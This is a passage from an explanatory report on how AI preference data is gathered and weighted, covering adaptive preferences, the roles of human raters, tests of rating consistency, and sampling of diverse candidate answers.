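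A cheaper approach is to describe the user to raters. In the warehouse example, developers could ask every rater which advice is better for someone with rent due on Friday, and which is better for someone with a year's savings. If raters with and without debts gave the same two answers, their original disagreement probably came from imagining different users. If they still disagreed, developers could show them accurate figures on graduates' earnings and see whether their choices changed. Any remaining disagreement would be better evidence of a difference in values, although it wouldn't show whether hardship had caused the difference.

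## If circumstances have shaped a preference, should it still count?

Suppose a woman grew up in a village where only boys could attend secondary school. At eleven she badly wanted to go. At thirty she runs a market stall, says she is content, and has no interest in studying. An AI company pays her to compare two answers to a question from another thirty-year-old woman, who asked how to use two free evenings a week. She picks answer A, which suggests ways to expand a small business, over answer B, which suggests a free evening course that leads to a school certificate.

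Suppose also that she could take a course like this for free and still isn't interested. Unlike some choices in the payday study, hers can't be due to a shortage of cash. She no longer wants schooling, although she probably would if the village had let girls attend. Philosophers have argued since the early 1980s about whether an adaptive preference like this should count as much as any other.

### Did she choose freely?

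The standard example comes from a fable in which a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, used it to argue against the utilitarian idea that a society should aim to satisfy people's wants. If satisfied wants are all that matter, keeping the fox away from the grapes does no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his lack of interest can't justify keeping them from him. In the same way, a government couldn't defend the lack of a girls' school by pointing out that the women of the village don't want one.

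In his book *Sour Grapes*, Elster adds that if people's wants adapted without limit, they would be satisfied with anything a government did, so their satisfaction could not help it decide what to do. The fox would also have been better off with the grapes, even if he managed well without them.

Elster's main charge is that adaptive preferences aren't autonomous, meaning that people haven't chosen them for themselves. He made an exception for character planning, in which people set out to change what they want. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, agrees but thinks Elster didn't fully explain why adaptive preferences aren't autonomous. He argues that adaptation relies on covert influence, which works only while the person is unaware of it. If the woman's interest in school faded through a process that would have stopped had she noticed it, her preference is not autonomous.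 If she decided at twenty to stop longing for school and put her energy into the stall, her preference may well be autonomous. Colburn adds that something may still be wrong with the situation of a person who has made such a decision.

This distinction is hard to apply to raters, because people can't report an influence that they are unaware of.

A preference that began under pressure can also become a person's own. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010), imagines Amy, whose parents forced her to practise tennis as a child because they hoped to get rich. As an adult, she is free of them and loves the game. Stopping her from playing would harm her, even though she didn't freely choose to take it up. Bruckner, in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009), looks at how people appraise a preference now. As Breakey explains the test, an adaptive preference is rational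 if the person would endorse it after examining it. The woman passes if she thinks about the missing school, perhaps with some anger, and still prefers her stall.

### Or has she lost something?

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum are more concerned with what deprived people go without. Sen wrote that someone with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone who grew up in better circumstances. The woman's contentment is real, but it is a poor measure of how well her life is going. In a survey, she might report the same life satisfaction as a woman who had ten years of school.

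Sen and Nussbaum would instead ask about people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) defends a list of central capabilities that a just society should secure for everyone. She acknowledges that many women haven't wanted some of these capabilities for themselves.

The philosopher Serene Khader also sees the problem as lost well-being, and accepts that cultures can differ about what a good life contains. Khader warns that describing deprived people as lacking autonomy encourages others to discount what they say. A charity that considered the woman incapable of deciding for herself might stop asking her about anything, even her business, which she understands better than its staff do. It would still have good reason to listen to her if it thought only that she had missed out on something valuable.

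Khader also warns outsiders against mistaking a sensible response to bad conditions for an adaptive preference. If employers in the woman's town don't hire women, with or without a certificate, then spending two evenings a week on the stall may be the best use of her time, and it is the employers who need to change.

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, rejects the focus on adaptation. Dorsey takes no position on whether the usual examples are problematic, but argues that if they are, it can't be because the preferences are adaptive. A hypothetical second woman helps show the appeal of this view. She grew up next to a good school that welcomed girls but never cared for it, and she has no more education than the stallholder. If a lack of schooling is bad for people, it is bad for both women, even though only the stallholder has adapted to her circumstances. Adaptation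 can also be harmless. As Breakey notes, Nussbaum accepts that children who give up wishing they could fly are better off for it.

Even if Dorsey is right, adaptation can make a preference less informative. Suppose half of all girls would benefit from secondary school. In places with a school, 20% of the girls who would benefit lose interest in it, as do 70% of those who wouldn't. If a woman from one of these places isn't interested in school, the chance that she would have benefited is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.7), or 22%. In places without a school, 90% of girls lose interest whether or not they would have benefited. If a woman from one of those places isn't interested, the chance that she would have benefited is still 50%, so we learn nothing from her lack of interest about whether school would have been good for her.

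### Five ways to stop wanting something

Breakey argues that critics of adaptive preferences have run together several different psychological changes. The table applies Breakey's five to the woman's case.

| Change | What she might say | Does she still want to study? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral condemnation | "I'd like to, but it's wrong for a woman." | Yes |
| Resignation | "I'd like to, but what I want doesn't matter." | Yes |
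| Hellenistic adaptation | "Wanting it made me miserable, so I let it go." | No |
| Sour grapes | "School is no use to anybody." | No, because of a belief she has no evidence for |
| Emotional habit | "I can't stand the thought of classrooms." | Yes, underneath the dislike |

Breakey named the third change after the Stoics and Epicureans of ancient Greece, who thought it unwise to want what one is unlikely to get. Breakey defends it, arguing that people who let go of hopeless desires are happier and depend less on others' goodwill. It can still go wrong when people are misinformed about their options. Breakey's example comes from the Stoic philosopher Epictetus, who described girls learning to place their hopes in pleasing men. The girls may not have known of other ways to be happy.

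On this account, many of the cases that worry Sen and Nussbaum don't involve changed preferences. Nussbaum describes Vasanti, a woman in an abusive marriage who seems to have thought abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. Breakey points out that Vasanti hated the abuse and was resigned to it, but never came to prefer it. The remedy for resignation is to challenge the belief that a person's wishes don't matter, which doesn't require overriding what the person wants.

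All five women would pick answer A, but asking each rater to choose for herself and then for a stranger's daughter could reveal differences between some of them. Someone who has given up her own wish to study might recommend the course to the girl, while someone who thinks school is useless would not.

The difference matters because Breakey thinks even a reasonable adaptive preference should count only for some purposes. The woman's preference gives her good reason to accept or refuse things for herself, so nobody should push her into a classroom. But it is a poor basis for deciding which opportunities other people get. Giving up on school made sense for her because there was no school, but other women may have one nearby.

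Preference data mostly serves the second purpose. The woman's click doesn't affect how she spends her own evenings, but it slightly changes the advice an AI system gives other people. If Breakey is right, an assistant should respect her lack of interest when she is the user, but developers should be much more cautious about letting it shape the advice others receive.

### The charge of paternalism

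Anyone who gives the woman's choice less weight is putting their own view of a good life ahead of hers. Nussbaum admits that her list of capabilities conflicts with many women's preferences about their own lives. She replies that the aim is to give people these options without requiring them to use them. A government that follows her list would open the course and leave the woman free to ignore it.

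Nussbaum concedes that this answers the charge only "to some extent". Her idea of choice emphasises critical reasoning, and many people don't live or decide that way. A woman who follows her family's customs without questioning them may not see a wider range of options as an improvement.

Bruckner's test is less paternalistic because the woman judges her own preference, but she would judge it by standards she learned in the same village. If she grew up believing that education is for men, she might endorse her lack of interest for that reason. Anyone who then set her endorsement aside would again be relying on an outsider's judgement. Khader assumes that people generally want their own lives to go well and looks for the barriers in their way, so an outsider has to find out why a choice might make sense before calling it adaptive.

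An AI assistant can often follow Nussbaum's approach easily. It can mention the course in one sentence, say what it costs and how long it takes, and then help with the stall if that is what the user wants. This is less intrusive than refusing to discuss the stall or bringing up the course in every conversation. But this is still somewhat paternalistic, because somebody has to decide which options are worth mentioning to people who didn't ask about them. A developer's decision would also reach far more people than a village charity's, and users would have little chance to argue with it.

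Leaving the course out would not avoid the problem. An assistant trained on the choices of women who had no school to attend might rarely mention courses to women in similar places, so some who could now attend one might never hear of it.

### Comfort shapes preferences too

Circumstances also shape the preferences of better-off raters, so their choices may not be a good guide to what the woman would have wanted with more options. A man whose parents and friends all have degrees may want one because he has never seriously considered anything else. If 90% of people with his upbringing want a degree whether or not it would benefit them, his enthusiasm is no better evidence of whether he would benefit than the woman's lack of interest is of whether she would.

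Breakey says preferences can adapt upwards as well as downwards. When people expect good things, they come to want them more strongly, and losing them hurts more. People also tend to raise their aspirations as they achieve more. Status and advertising can have similar effects. Colburn discusses the philosopher Roger Crisp's work on persuasive advertising, which may create desires through associations that buyers would find silly if they noticed them. People with money to spend are an obvious target for such advertising.

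Whether a rich person's adapted preferences are as faulty as a poor person's depends on what makes such preferences faulty. If the fault is hidden influence, as Colburn argues, then a rich person's taste for a prestigious career can be as faulty as a poor person's lack of ambition. If the fault is lost well-being, the cases differ, because the rich person's adaptation has probably not cost them their health or education. The well-being view gives developers a reason to worry more about preferences formed in deprivation, but no reason to use affluent people's preferences to correct them.

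Affluent raters may also know too little to judge the woman's options. They might pick answer B because certificates lead to jobs where they live. They may never have run a stall and may underestimate how much independence it gives a woman whose relatives would otherwise control her money. Replacing her choice with theirs would replace the influence of her circumstances with the influence of theirs.

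### What should an AI system follow instead?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) gives three reasons not to align AI with revealed preferences, the preferences that people's behaviour appears to show. People sometimes prefer things that harm them, and they have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. They also adapt their preferences to deprivation, so an AI system that follows their choices may act on data that is "heavily compromised" and reflects entrenched discrimination.

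Gabriel also notes that behaviour provides reliable information only about choices people actually face. The woman never chose between attending secondary school and staying away. Asking her to compare two written answers partly fills that gap, but she is giving an opinion about a life she hasn't tried.

Gabriel then considers having an AI system instead follow what people would want if they were informed and rational. This would correct for a belief that school is useless, but not for a preference that has really changed. Another option is to serve people's objective interests. Gabriel observes that most accounts of well-being include education, along with health, shelter and relationships, so this approach would favour at least mentioning the course. But it doesn't settle what to do when people's interests conflict, or whose interests count.

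Gabriel prefers to align AI with moral principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair. Such principles can combine respect for a person's wishes with limits based on their interests. The argument shows that an adapted choice shouldn't automatically decide what an AI system does, but it doesn't establish how much weight the choice should get.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a narrower target for AI systems, the standards appropriate to their social role, such as those of a good assistant. They argue that the people a system affects should negotiate these standards. Developers would then treat raters' choices as evidence about what good assistance involves, rather than as the goal.

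Several of the standards they suggest apply to the woman's case. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what someone wants, or that a preference in one setting applies in another. When a choice is hard, it helps the person make an informed decision without claiming to know which option is best. It also allows people's values to change, without manipulating them. An assistant that met these standards would tell the woman about the course and accept her answer. If she asked about the course again a year later, the assistant would not hold her earlier refusal against her.

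Under the proposal, developers could also ask raters whether a good adviser would mention the course to someone in the user's position, rather than which answer is better. The woman might say yes even though she would never go herself. Her answer would still depend on her experience, since people who have met only bossy officials may think poorly of advisers who volunteer suggestions. But developers would no longer be turning her own lack of interest into advice for everyone.

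An assistant that leaves room for values to change still needs some way to tell acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a clear test. Negotiation can also reproduce the problem it is meant to solve, because people who have learned to expect little may ask for little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss one account of fairness that offers some protection, because it requires standards that nobody could reasonably reject. The woman could have good reason to reject a standard even if she is resigned to accepting it, but somebody would still have to judge on her behalf what is reasonable.

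### What are raters there to do?

How much the woman's circumstances matter also depends on why developers are asking her. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to check, provide evidence, or exercise authority as representatives of the public. The table separates two kinds of evidence because they require different raters.

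| Raters' role | What a rater's circumstances mean | Whom to choose | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | A source of error, if they lead the rater away from the designers' view | People who judge as the designers would | Mostly as noise |
| Give evidence about facts | Possible bias or special knowledge | People with relevant expertise or experience | As a sign that someone is wrong |
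| Give evidence about a community's views | Part of what developers want to measure | A sample that resembles the community | As information to keep |
| Exercise authority | A reason to be represented | A random or representative sample | By a voting rule that people can accept as fair |

If raters are there to extend the designers' judgement, the woman is wrong whenever she disagrees with the designers, and they can overrule her whether or not her preference is adaptive. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 model from OpenAI. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time.

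A threshold like this can screen out people whose lives differ from the designers'. Suppose circumstances matter in one question in five, and a rater agrees with the designers on only 30% of those questions but 85% of the rest. The rater's overall agreement is 0.8 × 85% + 0.2 × 30%, or 74%, so the rater fails. An equally skilled rater with a background closer to the designers' would pass.

Raters who give evidence have more independence. Coyne puts an early Anthropic project in this category because its researchers mostly let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves and did not select them for agreement. When the evidence concerns facts, the woman's circumstances can help or hinder her. She may know better than any economist whether employers in her town hire women with certificates, but she may underestimate what a certificate is worth in a city she has never visited. Coyne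 draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people's social position affects what they can know. On this view, often only people in a given situation can foresee how a decision would harm them. If so, developers need raters from a wide range of situations, even if the mix doesn't match the population.

Adding more raters helps only if they tend to be right, as the 18th-century mathematician Condorcet showed. If 101 raters each have a 60% chance of answering a factual question correctly, and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, because they all learned the same false belief about school, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Hiring more women from the same village would then make the wrong answer look more certain.

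If developers want to know what a community thinks, an adaptive preference is no longer an error. A survey that left out women who don't want schooling would misreport what the village thinks. But as Elster pointed out, even if most people there don't want a girls' school, that is not a reason to do without one.

Raters with authority resemble what Coyne calls a "mini-legislature". Developers must follow their decisions because of who the raters are, and the raters don't have to prove they are right. The woman's vote would count whatever shaped her preference, just as elections don't exclude people who have given up hope. Coyne thinks raters could have this authority only if they were a random or representative sample of the public and developers had agreed to follow their decisions. The online workers and AI users who now supply most preference data don't meet these conditions. Even if they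 did, Elster's objection would still apply to their votes on what other people should be offered. Letting raters hear each other's reasons before they vote might help. A later section covers public deliberation with AI.

Problems arise when developers mix the roles. Coyne argues that raters can't both extend the designers' judgement and hold independent authority, because selecting them for agreement removes their independence. A company that screened its raters this way and then presented its model as reflecting the public's values would be shifting responsibility onto people who had no real say. Unclear instructions cause a related problem. If the company asks only which answer is more helpful, the woman might answer for herself, guess what the company wants, or guess what most people would say, and no one could tell from the record which she did.

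Coyne recommends choosing raters' role to suit the question, and collecting separate judgements where a task combines several questions, as advice about the evening course does. Whether a certificate raises women's wages in a particular town is a factual matter, so the best raters are people who know its job market. Whether the suggestion would offend people there depends on the community's standards, so a sample of the community should judge. Reasonable people continue to disagree about how much education matters compared with independence or time with family. Coyne thinks that either the designers or representatives of the public could properly decide such questions, and that the case for representatives is stronger when a decision greatly affects the public.

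The woman could therefore contribute to all three judgements, though she would have a different kind of standing in each. Developers would still have to combine the judgements into one piece of advice, and Coyne leaves open who should decide how much each one counts.

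## How can one tell a considered judgement from an answer made on the spot?

An answer a rater makes up on the spot may change when someone asks again, rewords the question or swaps the order of the options, while a considered judgement usually stays the same. Survey researchers have used tests like these for decades, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI developers should run them before deciding how to combine raters' choices.

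### Four kinds of response

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions twice, at different times, their answers were often only weakly related. Many people seemed to have answered without having an opinion. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish it from three other kinds of response. A constructed preference is one a person forms during the task from whatever comes to mind. A rater who has never thought about retraining might recommend the warehouse shifts after reading a sentence about bills, and the course after reading one about prospects. Each choice reveals something the rater cares about, but neither is settled. A measurement artefact comes from a fault in the task or from a rater who didn't read the answer. A genuine preference reflects the person's own values or tastes,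 even if they are still undecided.

The researchers sorted their 44 cases from PRISM, in which someone had given an identical answer very different scores:

| Kind of response | Cases | Example | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | The same reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | Leave out or count less |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
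| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that only repeated the user's message scored 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen raters |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | Use for training |

The sorting depended on the researchers' view of what people could plausibly care about. They classified every inconsistent score for a greeting as a non-attitude because they could not think of a reason to prefer one polite greeting to another. But PRISM's participants often saw several answers at once, so the same greeting may have looked worse beside a friendlier one.

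### Asking again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test in which 10 people compared pairs of AI answers and then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% when they had called it "slightly better".

An agreement rate of 68% has more than one explanation. Raters might have a mild preference about every pair and pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Or they might have a firm view about 36% of the pairs and choose at random for the rest, since 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68. In the first case every record carries some information, while in the second almost two-thirds carry none. Asking a third time wouldn't help, because under either explanation raters would make the same choice all three times for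 52% of pairs. With five showings the figures would be 33% and 40%, but few raters would put up with judging the same pairs five times.

Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of the items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats from each rater. Each rater therefore has to judge roughly 200 to 400 items. PRISM's participants gave about 46 ratings each, so the test suits long-serving contract workers better than survey participants or ordinary users.

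### Changing the wording and the order

To test the effect of wording, Ghafouri and colleagues used a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people in the US rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of requests seemed to ask for the same thing in different words. A rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases, and by more than 30 in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

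A single researcher decided which requests were equivalent, and the raters may have disagreed with those decisions. On average they scored the first reactor request 15 points higher than the second, which suggests that many of them found it more alarming. Large gaps were much more common for the two pairs with technical wording (24% and 22%) than for a pair about the education of Goldman Sachs executives (5%). Someone who doesn't know what boron does in a reactor could have a firm view about sabotage and still fail to recognise sabotage in one of the requests.

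To test whether order affects a rater's choice, researchers can show the same two answers again with their positions swapped. A rater who picks the left-hand answer both times is choosing out of habit and has shown no preference between the answers. People are often unaware of such habits. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody gave position as a reason.

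Wu also tested whether raters notice when someone switches their choice. Fifty people compared AI answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They failed to report 91% of these swaps, and many praised the answer they had rejected. Asking raters to explain their choices is therefore a weak check on whether they thought about them.

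The result doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary. The page no longer showed the two answers side by side, and people may have forgotten unfamiliar text. Some people who didn't report the swap still gave reasons that fitted their original choice.

Unstable choices between close answers can be especially damaging in training. Wu reversed 30% of the choices in a training set and found that reversing the least clear ones nearly destroyed what the reward model had learned, while reversing the clearest ones left it largely intact. Developers might not notice such a problem, because reversing a random 10% of choices lowered the reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

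### Does "helpful" mean the same thing to everyone?

A rater can pass all these tests and still interpret the question differently from other raters. Suppose a tenant asks about an eviction notice, and the AI lists the legal steps but offers no sympathy. Everyone might agree that the answer deserves 80 out of 100 for information and 40 for emotional support. If one group of raters takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean supportive, the first will score its helpfulness at 80 and the second at 40, and each group will repeat its score next week.

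Psychologists say a question has measurement invariance when it measures the same thing in every group. To check for it, researchers can match people from different groups who answer related questions similarly, then see whether they still differ on one item. They can also ask raters how they understood the question. These checks matter because, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, developers may need a personalised assistant if people's values really differ, but need a better question if people interpret it differently. In the eviction example, developers could ask for separate scores for information and support.

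People can share an idea of helpfulness that leaves out something important. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared ordinary people's judgements of emotional-support replies with those of two trained experts. The ordinary raters noticed only 60% of the cases where both experts agreed that a reply endorsed the user. Replies that differed in such ways received broadly similar helpfulness scores.

Groups may also use a rating scale differently. On a scale from 0 to 4, one person may give only 0s and 4s while another, who sees the same differences, stays between 1 and 3. The first person's scores will move an average more. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) proposes ways to separate how people use a scale from how they perceive harm. The methods check whether a rater gives higher scores to items that a reference group, either trained raters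 or the rest of the crowd, is more likely to judge unsafe, and whether the rater's scores distinguish unsafe items from safe ones. These checks are fairer to someone who never uses the top of the scale, but a person with an unusual view of harm could still do badly on them.

Asking raters to choose between two answers removes differences in how they use a scale, but not in what they think "helpful" means.

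### What happens when developers drop inconsistent raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues used PluriHarms to estimate how much inconsistent raters affect the results. They sorted the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected from random sets of the same rater's scores

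A low ratio means that the rater gave similar scores to requests on the same theme. The researchers then compared the half of raters with the lowest ratios to the other half.

In their summary, the researchers report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reverses the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests and moves the average rating by 13.2 points, but their detailed results show smaller effects. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and counted the request as harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% figure appears to add the two together, although a developer would apply only one of these filters. The 13.2 points are the gap between the two halves' average ratings, with the more consistent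 half rating requests as more harmful. Dropping the less consistent half would therefore raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

Verdicts were also unusually easy to reverse in this dataset, because its creators deliberately chose borderline requests. About 64% of them came from the middle three of eleven levels of harm.

A more basic problem with the ratio is that it compares scores for different requests. Suppose two raters' scores both have an expected variance of 900. One rater gives five requests about self-harm 85, 90, 95, 90 and 90, for a variance of 10 and a ratio of 0.01. The other gives them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, for a variance of 800 and a ratio of 0.89. The second rater looks far less consistent, but may have noticed that one request came from somebody trying to stay safe and another from somebody asking for methods. If asked again, this rater might give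 the same scores.

This may also explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. Someone who scores every request on a dangerous theme near 100 will have a high average and a low ratio. A filter based on the ratio could therefore remove people for making fine distinctions or for being more permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering improves reward models.

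### Who would a consistency filter remove?

Among the 97 raters in PluriHarms, income, education, ethnicity, age and politics did not significantly predict the inconsistency ratio. Women's ratios were slightly higher than men's, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

This is mildly reassuring about income, but the sample was small. The estimates do not rule out a difference of about 0.09 between people five steps apart on the income scale, which is roughly the typical difference between two raters. The test also didn't cover the circumstances most likely to make people inconsistent. Everyone rated requests in English, and the analysis did not include raters' first language, their hourly pay or how rushed they were.

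These omissions matter because a filter for consistency can remove people whose views are firm. Suppose all raters have equally firm views, but those who are hurried or reading in a second language lose track and choose at random on 30% of items, compared with 10% for everyone else. The first group will pick the answer they prefer 85% of the time. When an item is repeated, they will give the same answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the others. If a developer repeats 20 items and drops anyone who changes more than four answers, the filter will remove about 60% of the first group and 4% of the others. If the first group made up 20% of the raters before the filter, it would make up about 9% afterwards.

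*ARTICLE* (2024) warns that the common practice of dropping raters who disagree with the majority can silence minority views, and recommends checking whether raters are consistent with themselves instead. This is better for raters with unusual opinions who have time to read carefully, but it does little for those working to a deadline. Before removing inconsistent raters, a developer could give them more time, a translation or hourly pay, and see whether their answers become more consistent.

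### Tired and distressed raters

Some raters become less reliable during a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes one worker in a public set of image labels who was almost perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. The researchers chose this worker from 2,571 as a clear example, so the case isn't typical. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. In later batches, they gave the same label several times in a row more often and agreed with each other less. Both studies concern labelling, and neither shows how fatigue changes a choice between two AI answers.

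*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers what would happen if a rater's state, such as stress or distress, pushed many choices in the same direction. Suppose 20% of choices come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick a reassuring answer. If that answer would otherwise win half its comparisons, it would win 53% (50% + 0.2 × 15). Reinforcement learning can enlarge the difference. With the k = 3 setting from the Pell Grant example, a model that started with an even split would give the reassuring answer 59% of the time.

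Collecting more choices under the same conditions wouldn't remove this shift. It might also add less information than developers expect, because raters at one company often share schedules and see similar material. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and choices within a group have a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much information as 48 independent raters.

All these numbers are illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure any rater's state. Their evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who look at violent and abusive material, and they acknowledge having little direct evidence about people who compare AI answers. They predict that longer exposure to distressing content makes raters favour answers that offer immediate and unconditional validation. Testing this requires records that only AI companies and their contractors have.

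They also propose a pilot study that outsiders could run. It would give 200 requests to three versions of an open model, from successive stages of training, and measure features such as how early each reply validates the user's feelings. The pilot would test whether the measurements are reliable and whether the versions differ, but it couldn't show that strained raters had caused any difference.

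A retest can miss this kind of bias, because someone who is equally exhausted on Monday and Thursday may give the same answers both times.

### Moral judgements that change

People may also change their answers because they have thought more about the question. To study this, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2026). The patients differed in up to eight respects, including how many years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how long they had waited, and how much they used to drink.

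Each session contained 60 comparisons. Six of them appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. Of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions over up to two weeks, and the results cover only this group. People with irregular hours may have found it harder to return, but the study doesn't show whether they did.

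On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. Someone who does so 20% of the time would give the same answer to a repeated comparison 68% of the time, which matches the rate in the small retest of AI answers. People were more consistent when one patient was better in almost every respect, and less consistent when they weighed more factors or, modestly, when they took longer to decide.

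Consistency is an unreliable sign of careful thought. A participant who always favours the patient with more children will rarely give inconsistent answers, while one who weighs the number of children against waiting time and life expectancy may do so often. Filtering out inconsistent participants would keep the first and might remove the second.

The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session to see which factors mattered. They divided people by whether their answers and their fitted models were stable. The 147 people who were stable on both gradually relied on fewer factors. The 153 people who were unstable on both kept using many factors but changed how much weight they gave each one. AI models trained on individuals' choices had error rates about 16 percentage points higher for the second group than for the first. An assistant trained this way would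 therefore serve people with unsettled views less well, even if nobody filtered them out.

Keswani and colleagues point out that people may rely on fewer factors because they have grown tired and are looking only at what matters most to them, in which case their earlier choices are the better guide. But people may also do so because they have worked out what they think, which would make their later choices the better guide. Since the choices look the same either way, the researchers call for data on people's reasons as well as their decisions.

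### Stable answers can still be unconsidered

An adaptive preference can be stable. The stallholder who stopped wanting an education would probably choose business advice over the evening course today or next month, whatever the order of the answers or the wording of the question. She might also understand "helpful" as the developers do. She would pass every test in this section whether she had thought hard about school or had never let herself think about it. If years without options make people's expectations more settled, a consistency filter could even increase the influence of adaptive preferences.

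Someone whose judgement is sound can also fail these tests. A tenant offered $50 today or $60 later might take the $50 when the rent is due, but choose to wait for the $60 when asked again after payday. Both answers are sensible. A developer who asked the question both times without asking about money would record the tenant as an unreliable rater, and might discard the evidence that the first choice came from a constraint.

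A steady preference also doesn't prove that the preferred answer helps. *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025) reports that people's preferences between plans for solving maths and trivia questions did not accurately predict which plans helped them. The researchers could check accuracy and speed, but nobody can score the stallholder's choice that way, so finding out whether it is considered would mean asking what she knows about the course and why she doesn't want it.

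## How can preference data be collected and weighted so that each group counts?

A rater can record a preference only if a developer recruits them and shows them an answer they would want. A low-income student with stable, well-considered opinions can't choose an answer about financial aid if they never see one, and they have little influence if they are one of a handful among a thousand better-off raters.

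### Showing raters answers that differ

Candidate answers usually come from language models, which tend to give similar answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, a study led by researchers at Meta, measured this with 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or a wedding toast. For each request, the researchers picked one answer from each end of a scale of values and a balanced one from the middle. For most requests, they used one of two scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy. The second scale is more relevant to hardship.

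The polling company YouGov showed these answers, along with a standard one from Meta's Llama model, to nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In every country, people's choices spread widely across both scales. But when 21 models answered the same requests in English, their answers were almost entirely on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may vary more.

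Running a model several times doesn't solve the problem. Developers typically sample up to four answers independently, with some randomness in the wording. On average, such sets included a traditional answer only 15% of the time and a survival answer 30% of the time. More randomness didn't reliably widen the range. The models could write traditional and survival answers on request but rarely did so by default.

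Negatively correlated sampling makes each answer in a set less likely to resemble the others. To do this, the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". Of the resulting sets, 60% included a traditional answer and 53% included a survival answer. If every independent draw had the same chance of producing a survival answer, it would take eight or nine draws to have a 53% chance of getting at least one.

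To see how this affects training, the researchers combined PRISM's requests with three sets of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the rater, always choosing the answer closer to one value. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices, and GPT-4o then judged whether the trained model or the original expressed that value better in its answers. A model that had learned nothing would win about 50% of the time. The table shows how often a small Llama model won after direct preference optimisation.

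| Value to be learned | Independent answers from one model | PRISM's answers from 21 models | Negatively correlated answers from one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |
| Secular | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |

Asking one model for contrasting answers worked much better than collecting answers from 21 models. The other training methods mostly showed the same pattern, but giving the small model ten example choices did not teach it survival values with any of the three sets.

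GPT-4o both made the choices and marked the results, so the experiment shows that the contrasting answers differed enough to learn from, but not that human raters would choose according to these values. The developer still decides which contrasts matter. A request for "diverse values" might produce four attitudes to college essays and nothing about paying for college, so a developer who cares about low-income students should also ask for answers that differ in cost. Adding answers can also change the order of the existing ones, as in the earlier three-answer example.

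The researchers used negatively correlated sampling to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of answers, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same text.

### Building preference data from a survey

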